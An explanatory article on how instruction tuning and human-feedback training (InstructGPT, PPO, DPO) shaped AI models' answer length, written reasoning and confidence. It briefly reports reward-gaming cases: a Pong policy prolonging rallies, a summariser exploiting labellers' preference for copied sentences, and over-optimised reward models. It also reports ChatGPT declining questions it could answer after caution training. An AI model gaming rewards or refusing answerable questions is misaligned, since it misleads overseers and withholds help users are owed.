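# Instruction tuning with human feedback and its effect on how AI assistants reason

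## Language models before instruction tuning, 2017 to 2021

Instruction tuning with human feedback turns a language model, a program that predicts text, into an assistant that carries out requests. People write example answers for the model to imitate, then compare answers the model produces, and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI published the best-known version, InstructGPT, in 2022, though most of its ingredients are older. Modern AI assistants descend from InstructGPT. The training affects how well a model follows instructions, whether it works through a problem in writing or answers at once, and how sure it sounds. These effects have changed since 2022 because developers changed what the example answers showed and what the training rewarded.

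### What a base model does

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, most of it from the web. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to give a higher probability to the token that came next. To write, the model picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, was a base model with 175 billion parameters.

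A base model continues a prompt with text that is likely to come next, and nothing in its training marks a question as something to answer. On the web, a question may be followed by its answer, but it may also be part of a quiz or a list of similar questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives examples from GPT-3. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories. Given some code and asked what a list in it was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT's developers, who wrote the paper, chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time.

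In 2020 the usual remedy was to put solved examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot use. The prompt typically contains 10 to 100 examples, and the model continues the pattern without changing its weights. In zero-shot use the prompt contains only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller dataset, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for a single task.

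In fine-tuning, the data normally contain the right output and the model learns to reproduce it. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the right output. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. A language model is already a policy, because it chooses the next token (the action) based on the text so far (the situation). The reward may come only after the whole answer is complete.

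### One problem, answered with and without steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt first shows one solved problem, about tennis balls. If that example gives only its result, the model also gives only a result, called a direct answer, and its answer of 27 is wrong. If the example spells out its steps, the model first writes steps of its own, called a chain of thought. It writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and then answers 9. The apple problem is the same both times, so the form of the example alone determined whether the model wrote any reasoning.

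*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) traces language models' difficulty with addition to the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 96 in the largest GPT-3. If the reply has to open with the result, the model must do the whole calculation in one pass, however hard the problem is. Writing out the steps first loosens this limit, because each extra token adds another pass through the layers and so more computation. The model can also read earlier tokens, so a result from one pass becomes an input to the next.

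Nye and colleagues had language models write out their working in a space they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the training text adds 9 and 7, records a 6 and a carry of 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, and finally gives 86. Each line requires only one small sum, using the line above. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten. Models without the scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while the accuracy of models with it improved with size. On evaluating polynomials, a model with 137 billion parameters and four examples in its prompt got 20.1% correct with a scratchpad, compared with 8.8% without one.

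Scratchpads do not always improve accuracy. When the same researchers trained a model on just 374 programming tasks and asked it to predict the output of Python programs, the version that used a scratchpad scored 5% and the version that answered directly scored 10%. A model has to learn to write useful steps before they can help, and 374 tasks were evidently too few for that.

Extra computation alone does not seem to explain the benefit either. Wei and colleagues prompted models to write a row of dots before the answer, which supplies more tokens but no intermediate results to read back. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answers, and it was also about the same when the reasoning came after the answer. These results suggest that the content of the steps matters and that the steps have to come first, though the experiment tested only prompting and leaves open what a model might learn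 to do with dots. A scratchpad keeps intermediate results available but does not validate the move from one to the next, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so a wrong carry in an addition makes the total wrong.

### Length, reasoning and confidence

An answer's length, its confidence, and whether it gives reasoning before the result are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose a model replies to the apple problem: "27. Apples are a popular fruit, cafeterias buy them in bulk, and a sensible kitchen keeps some in reserve." That answer is fairly long, but it gives the number first, and nothing in it leads to 27. "Maybe 9?" is short and unsure. Real answers also mix these properties. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 was asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin. It replied in two unhedged sentences that the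 pumpkin is a strong magnet and that the ball will bounce off it.

Sounding confident is a fault only when a model is less accurate than it sounds. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The table uses invented numbers for two models that each answer 300 questions.

| Confidence in the answer | Number of answers | Right, model A | Right, model B |
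|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 41 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 55 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 68 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B is overconfident by 9, 15 and 22 percentage points in the three rows, an average of about 15. Researchers call this average, weighted by the number of answers in each row, the expected calibration error. It doesn't measure accuracy. A model that gets only half its answers right and gives each one 50% confidence has an error of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

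Where the confidence figure comes from matters a good deal, because there are several ways to get one and they need not agree.

Token probability is the probability that a model assigns to the next token it could write, such as "9" after "The answer is". It is exact, but it applies to a particular wording rather than to the claim being expressed. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) note in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that the many ways of saying yes share the probability between them, so the word "yes" may get a low probability. In a chain of thought, the probability of a token also depends on the steps already written. Once a model has written "3 + 6 =", it will assign nearly all the probability to "9", even if the 3 was wrong.

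Sampled confidence is how often a model gives the same final answer, however it words the reply. To measure it, researchers ask the model the same question many times, sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities, and count the final answers. If 62 out of 100 replies end in 9, the sampled confidence in 9 is 62%. Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, as a number ("90% sure") or in words ("definitely"). A model could write "definitely 9" in all 62 of those replies and "definitely 27" in the other 38. A reader who sees a single reply sees only the stated confidence.

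### Learning from human comparisons

The use of human preferences as a training signal for deep reinforcement learning took shape outside language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, were interested in tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily write a reward for, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed a person two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. (People found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent scores.) A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the choices by giving each clip a number, on this assumption:

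P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. As with Elo ratings in chess, only the difference matters. If the totals are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either clip. A clip whose total is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being picked, and one whose total is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to maximize predicted reward, while people kept comparing new clips. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

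The fresh clips mattered because when Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons collected at the start of training, the policy could drift into behaviour that the reward model rated incorrectly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, with 774 million parameters. Human labellers picked the best of four texts. To make the model's prose more cheerful or more descriptive, 5,000 such choices were enough. The reward had two parts:

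R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The first part, r, is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second, the KL penalty, compares the answer's probability under the model being trained, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ. It lowers the reward for answers that have become much more likely during training, and β sets how strongly. Without the penalty, the model can learn to produce incoherent text that scores well.

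Training on summaries went less smoothly. After 60,000 labels the model mostly copied, and on news articles 98% of the sentences in its summaries came whole from the source. Labellers still preferred its summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate and very quick to check. The model had learned the labellers' shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

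A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, again used Reddit posts but supervised the labellers much more closely, who now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. They first fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries, then trained a reward model on comparisons, then applied reinforcement learning with the KL penalty. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

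Part of the improvement came from writing longer summaries. For the model with 6.7 billion parameters, length differences accounted for about a third of its advantage over imitation alone. The reward model also favoured longer summaries, more strongly than people did. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. Stiennon and colleagues also found that optimising too strongly against an early reward model made the summaries worse, as its predicted scores kept rising while human approval fell.

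None of this work tested written reasoning. The summaries were limited to fewer than 48 tokens, too short for a chain of thought, and the reward model scored only the finished text.

### Instruction tuning on academic tasks

Other researchers taught base models to follow instructions without collecting new human judgements. In their 2021 paper on zero-shot learners, Wei and colleagues at Google named this practice instruction tuning. They took 62 existing research datasets and wrote ten templates for each, so that a film review labelled "positive" became a question about the review's sentiment with "positive" as the answer. They then fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture to produce FLAN, and tested it on types of task they had withheld from training. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, but models with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at the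 withheld tasks after the same tuning.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) did much the same in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, also with a collection of 62 datasets. Their 11-billion-parameter model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 withheld datasets at about a sixteenth of the size.

The answers these models imitated were mostly short. One T0 template asks whether a second sentence is true if the first is, and the target is "yes", "maybe" or "no". For questions about a passage, the model may only have to copy the relevant words. Translation and summarisation require longer outputs, but not intermediate steps. Both projects allowed targets of up to 256 tokens, enough for the steps of an arithmetic problem, so the brevity came from the datasets, whose makers had wanted answers that a computer could score. To test T0 on multiple-choice questions, Sanh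 and colleagues took the listed option with the highest probability, so the model did not have to write anything. Neither project set out to study written reasoning, but a model that imitates hundreds of thousands of such pairs is repeatedly trained to give the result directly after the question.

The tasks were also a poor match for what people wanted from a language model. Ouyang and colleagues report that about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers were for classification and question answering, while roughly 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, their labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time over the FLAN model's and 79% over the T0 model's. An open-ended request has no label to score against, but people can still say which of two replies they prefer. The researchers therefore trained InstructGPT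 by applying the comparison method from the summarisation work to requests of every kind, starting from a model trained to imitate answers written by people.

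## The InstructGPT procedure, step by step

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters in the same three stages that Stiennon and colleagues used for their work on summaries. They first trained the models to imitate human-written answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then trained a reward model, and finally applied reinforcement learning. Researchers call the last two stages together reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

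OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It selected them with a test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the labellers wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI trained an early model on their answers and released it in January 2021. Most of the later prompts came from customers who tried that model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the company's models. The researchers kept at most about 200 prompts per customer, and they tested the finished models on prompts from customers whose requests they had not used in training. More than 96% of the data was in English.

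### Supervised fine-tuning

The SFT dataset held 12,725 training prompts, and labellers wrote all but 1,430 of them. One prompt contains a recipe for stuffed zucchini and a request for a shopping list. The labeller answered with only a list of ingredients. GPT-3 instead continued the recipe, adding an oven temperature and a baking time.

To learn from the labeller's list, the model predicts each token of the list in turn, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Each token adds the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it to the loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce. A token given a probability of 25% adds 1.39, and one given 90% adds 0.11. As training makes the labeller's wording more probable, the model learns the form of the answers as well as their content, including whether any working comes before the result.

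Ouyang and colleagues trained the models on the demonstrations for 16 passes. After one pass, the models were getting worse at predicting demonstrations they had not seen, which is normally a reason to stop. The researchers continued because further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings, and they chose the final version by its reward model score. Evidently, a model can get worse at predicting one person's exact wording and still write answers that people like better.

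### The reward model

For the ranking stage, the researchers gathered 33,207 training prompts, about 80% of them from customers. For each prompt, a labeller saw four to nine answers, mostly from SFT models. The labeller rated each answer from 1 to 7, marked faults such as invented facts, and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. The researchers instructed labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness at this stage, but reversed that order for the final tests of the models.

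Each ranking yields a comparison for every pair of answers. Ranking four answers gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so there were about ten times as many comparisons as prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. They replaced its last layer, which outputs a probability for every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number, used as a score for a complete answer to a given prompt. They used the same reward model to train all three sizes of InstructGPT, the largest of which was about 30 times its size. They chose the smaller reward model because versions with 175 billion parameters were less stable in training and took far more computation to use.

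As in Christiano and colleagues' work with simulated robots, the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference. If a labeller preferred answer A to answer B, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, and σ turns a difference between scores into a probability. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the reward model predicts a 69% chance that a labeller prefers A. If the labeller does prefer A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller prefers B, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. The loss for a prompt is the average over all its pairs.

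When nine answers are ranked, each one appears in eight pairs, so the pairs overlap a good deal. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed the overfitting. It also reduced computation, because the model had to score each answer only once. The researchers also shifted all the scores by the same amount, which does not affect the model's predicted preferences, so that the labellers' own demonstrations had an average score of zero.

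Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which limits how well any model can predict an individual's choice. To see how much the reward model depended on particular people, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% by labellers in the group left out, compared with 50% for random guessing. They therefore matched a labeller's choice about as often as another labeller did. These figures are averages over mostly open-ended requests, so they don't show how well a reward model could judge arithmetic.

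### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The last stage used 31,144 prompts, all from customers, and no new human labels. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the exchange ends. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to update the model's weights from these scores. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

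PPO works in rounds. In each round, InstructGPT generated 512 answers to randomly drawn prompts. A separate network, called the value function, estimated the reward to expect given the text so far. This estimate is needed because prompts differ in difficulty. For example, a score of 0.9 is poor on a prompt where the model usually gets 1.1. PPO calls the difference between the actual and expected reward the advantage. It makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

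A large change based on one batch of answers can ruin a model. PPO therefore limits how far changing a token's probability can improve the training objective within a round, and InstructGPT set the limit at a 20% change. If a token had a probability of 30% when the model wrote it and its advantage is positive, raising that probability improves the objective only up to 36%. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability helps only down to 24%. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the 20% limit and −0.39 without a limit.

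After each round, the model writes new answers using its updated weights. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 answers over 500 rounds, or about eight answers per prompt. Developers can then collect rankings of the new model's answers, train a new reward model and repeat the process, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from SFT models.

The reward model gives the finished answer a single score, which does not separate sound reasoning steps from faulty ones. The value function helps spread the credit over the tokens, but if an answer with a mistake in its working gets a high score, PPO makes the mistake more probable along with the rest of the answer.

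### The full objective

Ouyang and colleagues kept the KL penalty from the earlier work on summaries and also experimented with an extra term for ordinary text:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

E stands for an average, the first over prompts x and the answers y that the model writes to them. As before, π is the probability under the model in training, and ρ is the probability under the model it started from. The second average is over passages z from GPT-3's original training data, so the objective also rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The KL coefficient β was 0.02, and the weight γ on the pretraining term was 27.8.

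The researchers trained the starting model ρ separately from the 16-pass SFT model. They used two passes over the demonstrations and mixed in 10% pretraining data from GPT-3, because that gave the best results after PPO.

Suppose the reward model scores a 50-token answer at 1.5, and training has made each of its tokens 1.65 times as probable as in the starting model. The natural logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, so the log ratio over 50 tokens is about 25. The penalty is 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, and the reward is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. An answer that scores only 1.2 but whose probability has not changed has no penalty, so its reward is higher, at 1.2.

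PPO's 20% limit restrains the change within one round, but 500 small changes can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty instead depends on the total distance from the starting model. In the researchers' tests, labellers' ratings were highest with β at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with β at 0 or 2.

### The ideal solution

Without the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took from earlier research and put to a new use. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers y:

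Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log (π(y) / ρ(y)) ]

Now define a new set of probabilities, π*. Multiply each old probability by e^(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r(y) = β log (π*(y) / ρ(y)) + β log Z

Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective makes ρ cancel and leaves

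β log Z − β Σ π(y) log (π(y) / π*(y))

The first part does not depend on π. The sum in the second part is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. In this ideal solution, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

The ideal solution only reweights answers the starting model could already write, because an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score. But with β at 0.02, small differences in score change the probabilities a lot. Suppose the starting model shows its working in 10% of its answers to a question and answers directly in the other 90%. If the reward model scores every direct answer 0.05 higher than the answers with working, the odds shift by a factor of e^(0.05/0.02), about 12, and the share of answers with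 working falls to about 1%. If it scores the answers with working 0.05 higher instead, their share rises to about 58%.

A score difference of 0.05 means, by the preference formula, that labellers choose one form over the other only 51% of the time. The example is invented, and 500 rounds of PPO may not come close to the ideal solution. But the objective has no term for reasoning itself, so whether the model ends up writing out its working depends on how often it did so at the start and which form scores higher. Even a slight preference among labellers could in principle change the outcome.

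Rafailov and colleagues used the solution to remove the reward model altogether, in a method they named direct preference optimisation (DPO). The rearranged equation expresses an answer's reward through the language model's own probabilities, apart from β log Z. That part is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the pairwise loss subtracts one reward from the other:

loss = −log σ( β log (π(A) / ρ(A)) − β log (π(B) / ρ(B)) )

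A developer can minimise this loss directly on human comparisons, without reinforcement learning or generating answers during training. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer by 3 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 5, the difference is 0.8 and the loss is again 0.37. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's did 57% of the time. DPO is simpler than PPO but is designed to reach the same solution, so a preference for direct answers in the comparisons would still carry over to the model.

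### What labellers preferred, and what it cost

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. GPT-3 improved when its prompt began with examples of instructions and good responses, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find the best such opening. Labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

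These labellers came from the same team that had supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might simply have learned their particular tastes. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group, who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts came from people writing for an early InstructGPT, which could also have favoured it, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The preference for InstructGPT therefore looks solid, at least among contractors of this kind. It concerns overall quality on everyday requests, and a labeller could prefer an answer without checking its reasoning.

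InstructGPT's training took little computation compared with GPT-3's. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second kept up for a day. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which announced InstructGPT in January 2022, argued that so little training could teach a model few new abilities, and that it mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The small amount of computation makes this plausible but does not prove it. The ideal solution also supports this view, because it only reweights answers that the starting model could give.

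InstructGPT also made up fewer facts. On tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, GPT-3 invented something in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT still invented a detail in its reply to the zucchini prompt. Its shopping list includes a pound of ground beef, although the recipe gives no amount for the beef.

The SFT models, which only imitated people's answers, invented information less often than the InstructGPT models, which went on to reinforcement learning, so human preferences may not explain this improvement. A chart in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% for SFT and 17% for InstructGPT, with the three model sizes combined. The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT, but either figure is more than twice the SFT rate. The SFT models may have had fewer chances to invent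 if their replies were very short, as Ouyang and colleagues suspected they were in a separate test of toxic language.

### Two accounts of truthfulness

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their results section, they call the improvement small but significant.

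The two descriptions rest on different scoring. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it relied on an automatic scorer, a version of GPT-3 that its makers had fine-tuned to predict human judgements. The OpenAI chart gives 22% for GPT-3 and 41% for InstructGPT, which is roughly double. Evans, Lin and Hilton, who had created TruthfulQA, published a post the following month in which people checked a random sample of the answers, and InstructGPT's results were lower. (Hilton was also one of InstructGPT's developers.)

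They suggested two reasons why the scorer's ratings had been too high. InstructGPT's answers were long and usually mentioned a concrete claim, so they seemed informative even when they did not assert that claim. They also contained many caveats, which had tended to accompany true answers in the scorer's training data.

The results section of the March paper uses human ratings, but the introduction seems to have kept the January claim. The human ratings are the better evidence, and they show only a small gain in truthfulness. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

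### The alignment tax

RLHF made GPT-3 worse on several academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, and they worried that it would give developers a reason to prefer models without such training. They added the pretraining term to the objective to reduce the loss. The table shows scores out of 100 for the models with 175 billion parameters when the prompt contained no solved examples.

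| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF without the pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (pick the likely continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| DROP (counting and comparing within a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The pretraining term more than made up the loss on HellaSwag and recovered most of it on SQuAD and translation. In tests on the smallest model, the researchers tried strengthening the KL penalty instead. They raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, but the losses on SQuAD and DROP remained and the reward model's scores fell sharply.

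DROP is the closest of these tests to reasoning. One question gives the percentages of a city's population in five age groups and asks which group is the second largest. SFT alone lowered the score by almost 12 points, and the pretraining term recovered very little. With solved examples in the prompt, however, the SFT model scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3. The SFT model had apparently kept the ability but lost points for the form of its answers. DROP scores an answer by its overlap with a short target such as "25 to 44", so a correct answer in a full sentence can score badly. RLHF without the pretraining term seems to have done more lasting harm, because that model scored only 27.8 even with examples, compared with 33.3 for InstructGPT.

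These scores can't show whether working through the problems would have helped InstructGPT. The researchers cut off every answer at its first line break, so a reply with several lines of working would have lost all but the first.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers who used its language models in their own software. The versions it supplied were trained on the same human data as those in the paper, but by a slightly different method that the company did not describe at the time.

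OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and described its training as the InstructGPT method with small changes to the data (OpenAI, 2022). It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3. For the demonstrations, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data to the same dialogue format and mixed it with these conversations. For the comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and generated several alternatives, which the trainers ranked. OpenAI then trained a reward model and used PPO as before, and repeated the process several times.

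The company warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and it gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth, since the reward came from a prediction of what trainers would like. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. The demonstrations could also mislead the model, because the best answer depends on what the model has learned, but trainers write from their own knowledge. When a trainer confidently states a fact that the model never learned, imitation can teach the model to sound equally sure about other things it hasn't learned.

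## What the first training data taught about length, reasoning and doubt

The demonstrations, the customers' requests and the labellers' instructions all influenced how InstructGPT answered. Ouyang and colleagues describe all three, mostly in their appendices, in enough detail to work out roughly what the training rewarded.

### Short demonstrations

The median demonstration was 18 tokens long for prompts that labellers wrote themselves and 39 for customers' prompts. One labeller explained the word "serendipity" and asked for a sentence that used it. The demonstration was a single 14-word sentence, about the median length. The sums alone for the apple problem, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, would also fit into 18 tokens, but a longer calculation or an explanation in full sentences would not.

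The answers were short partly because of how OpenAI built many of the labellers' prompts. Early in the project, labellers wrote a general instruction together with several queries and their answers. The instruction might be to give the sentiment of a tweet, with "Positive" or "Negative" as each answer. The researchers made each query into a training prompt by putting other queries and their answers in front of it. Ten tweets could give ten prompts, each with nine solved examples and a one-word answer for the model to learn. The added examples also help explain why the labellers' prompts were so long, with a median of 324 tokens compared with 67 for customers' prompts.

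The published quartiles and mean imply that the longest quarter of the demonstrations for labellers' prompts held at least 55% of their tokens. Since every token adds to the training loss, long answers had a disproportionate influence. But whether an answer starts with the result or with working depends on its first few tokens, and a short demonstration counts as much as a long one for those tokens.

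Length alone does not show whether a demonstration contains reasoning. The researchers printed five demonstrations, selected from 15 to show a range of tasks. None shows reasoning before the answer, though none of the tasks really requires it. The tasks include the shopping list, three questions about a news story and a simple explanation of the lump people feel in their chest when they are anxious.

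InstructGPT's answer was longer than the labeller's in four of the five cases, so it did not just copy the labellers' brevity. Its answer for "serendipity" was 55 words long and started with a definition that was already in the prompt.

InstructGPT's answers also sounded less sure than the labeller's. The labeller stated the causes of the anxious feeling outright, while InstructGPT began with "a variety of factors" that "may" contribute. When asked for a positive sign in an article about unemployment, the labeller wrote that the jobless rate had fallen from 15% to 8.4%. InstructGPT wrote that a positive sign "could be" that recent job gains were greater than in earlier months, although the article says that the gains had slowed. The extra length and hedging don't look like imitation of the demonstrations, but five samples are too few to establish where they came from.

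### What customers asked for

Labellers sorted the customers' prompts in the ranking data by use. The prompts for reinforcement learning had a similar mix of uses. The examples in the table are based on prompts the researchers wrote to resemble real requests.

| Use | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new text | 45.6% | A story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open questions | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
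| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | A conversation with a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarising | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a young pupil |
| Classification | 3.5% | Name the language of some computer code |
| Other | 3.5% | Look up "cowboy" on Google |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% | What is the moral of this story? |
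| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

InstructGPT's prompt categories don't include mathematics, logic or planning. Arithmetic problems would probably have counted as open questions, closed questions or "other", which together make up only 18.5% of the prompts. Computer code, where working through steps often helps, was a tiny minority of the training data. Among the example prompts for InstructGPT, the closest to a calculation is a question about how to take the derivative of the sine function, which requires recalling a rule. The researchers generally told labellers to skip comparisons that needed expertise they lacked, which may have removed some of the harder technical requests.

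One of the example prompts even requires the answer before the reasoning. It asks for a rating of how sarcastic a text is and an explanation, then ends with "Rating:", so the natural continuation is a number. In the chain-of-thought experiments, reasoning that came after the answer did not improve accuracy.

### The labellers' instructions

For the final tests, the researchers told labellers that a helpful answer uses clear language and addresses the question the user meant to ask. It should not ramble, run too long or repeat information from the question. In borderline cases, labellers were to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

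These rules do not mention written working, so labellers could judge it differently. One might take the rules as a reason to mark it down, since working makes an answer longer and often restates the numbers in the question, while another might find that the explanation makes the answer clearer.

It is also unclear how closely these rules match the ones used in training. The excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues printed and the longer document that OpenAI links from the project's code repository are both instructions for the final tests, and the instructions changed during the project. In training, labelers were told to put helpfulness first, so they were more likely than in the final tests to prefer a useful-looking answer with a mistake in it. Even in the final tests, they could prefer such an answer if it was much more helpful than the alternative, only slightly less truthful or harmless,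 and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

Besides written rules, OpenAI gave labellers feedback on specific examples and talked to them informally. The form on which labellers marked faults had eleven yes-or-no items, but none for unsound reasoning or for answers that sounded too sure.

### One score for the whole answer

Since each answer gets a single score, mistakes in its working can go unnoticed. Suppose a reply to the apple problem says that 23 − 20 = 4 and 4 + 6 = 9. The two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is right. The reply scores lower than a correct solution only if the reward model has learned to detect such mistakes. Nobody checked or credited individual steps, although researchers did so in later work.

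Giving each answer a single score does not in itself discourage reasoning. The reward model scores the whole answer, including any working, and labellers may like to see how the result was reached. Working can also raise the score by making the result correct more often, but only if the scorer can recognise a correct result.

Whether training favours working a problem out depends on how well the scorer can tell right answers from wrong ones. In an invented example, a model gets 40% of problems right when it answers directly and 70% when it works them out. An answer that looks right scores 1 and an answer that looks wrong scores 0, but a worked answer loses 0.2 points for its extra length. If the scorer can always tell right from wrong, direct answers average 0.4 and worked answers average 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so training favours working. If every answer looks right to the scorer, direct answers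 average 1 and worked answers average 0.8, so training favours direct answers.

InstructGPT's reward model presumably fell between these extremes. It may have scored results well on easy questions, but on hard ones labellers would have had to solve the problem themselves to rank the answers correctly.

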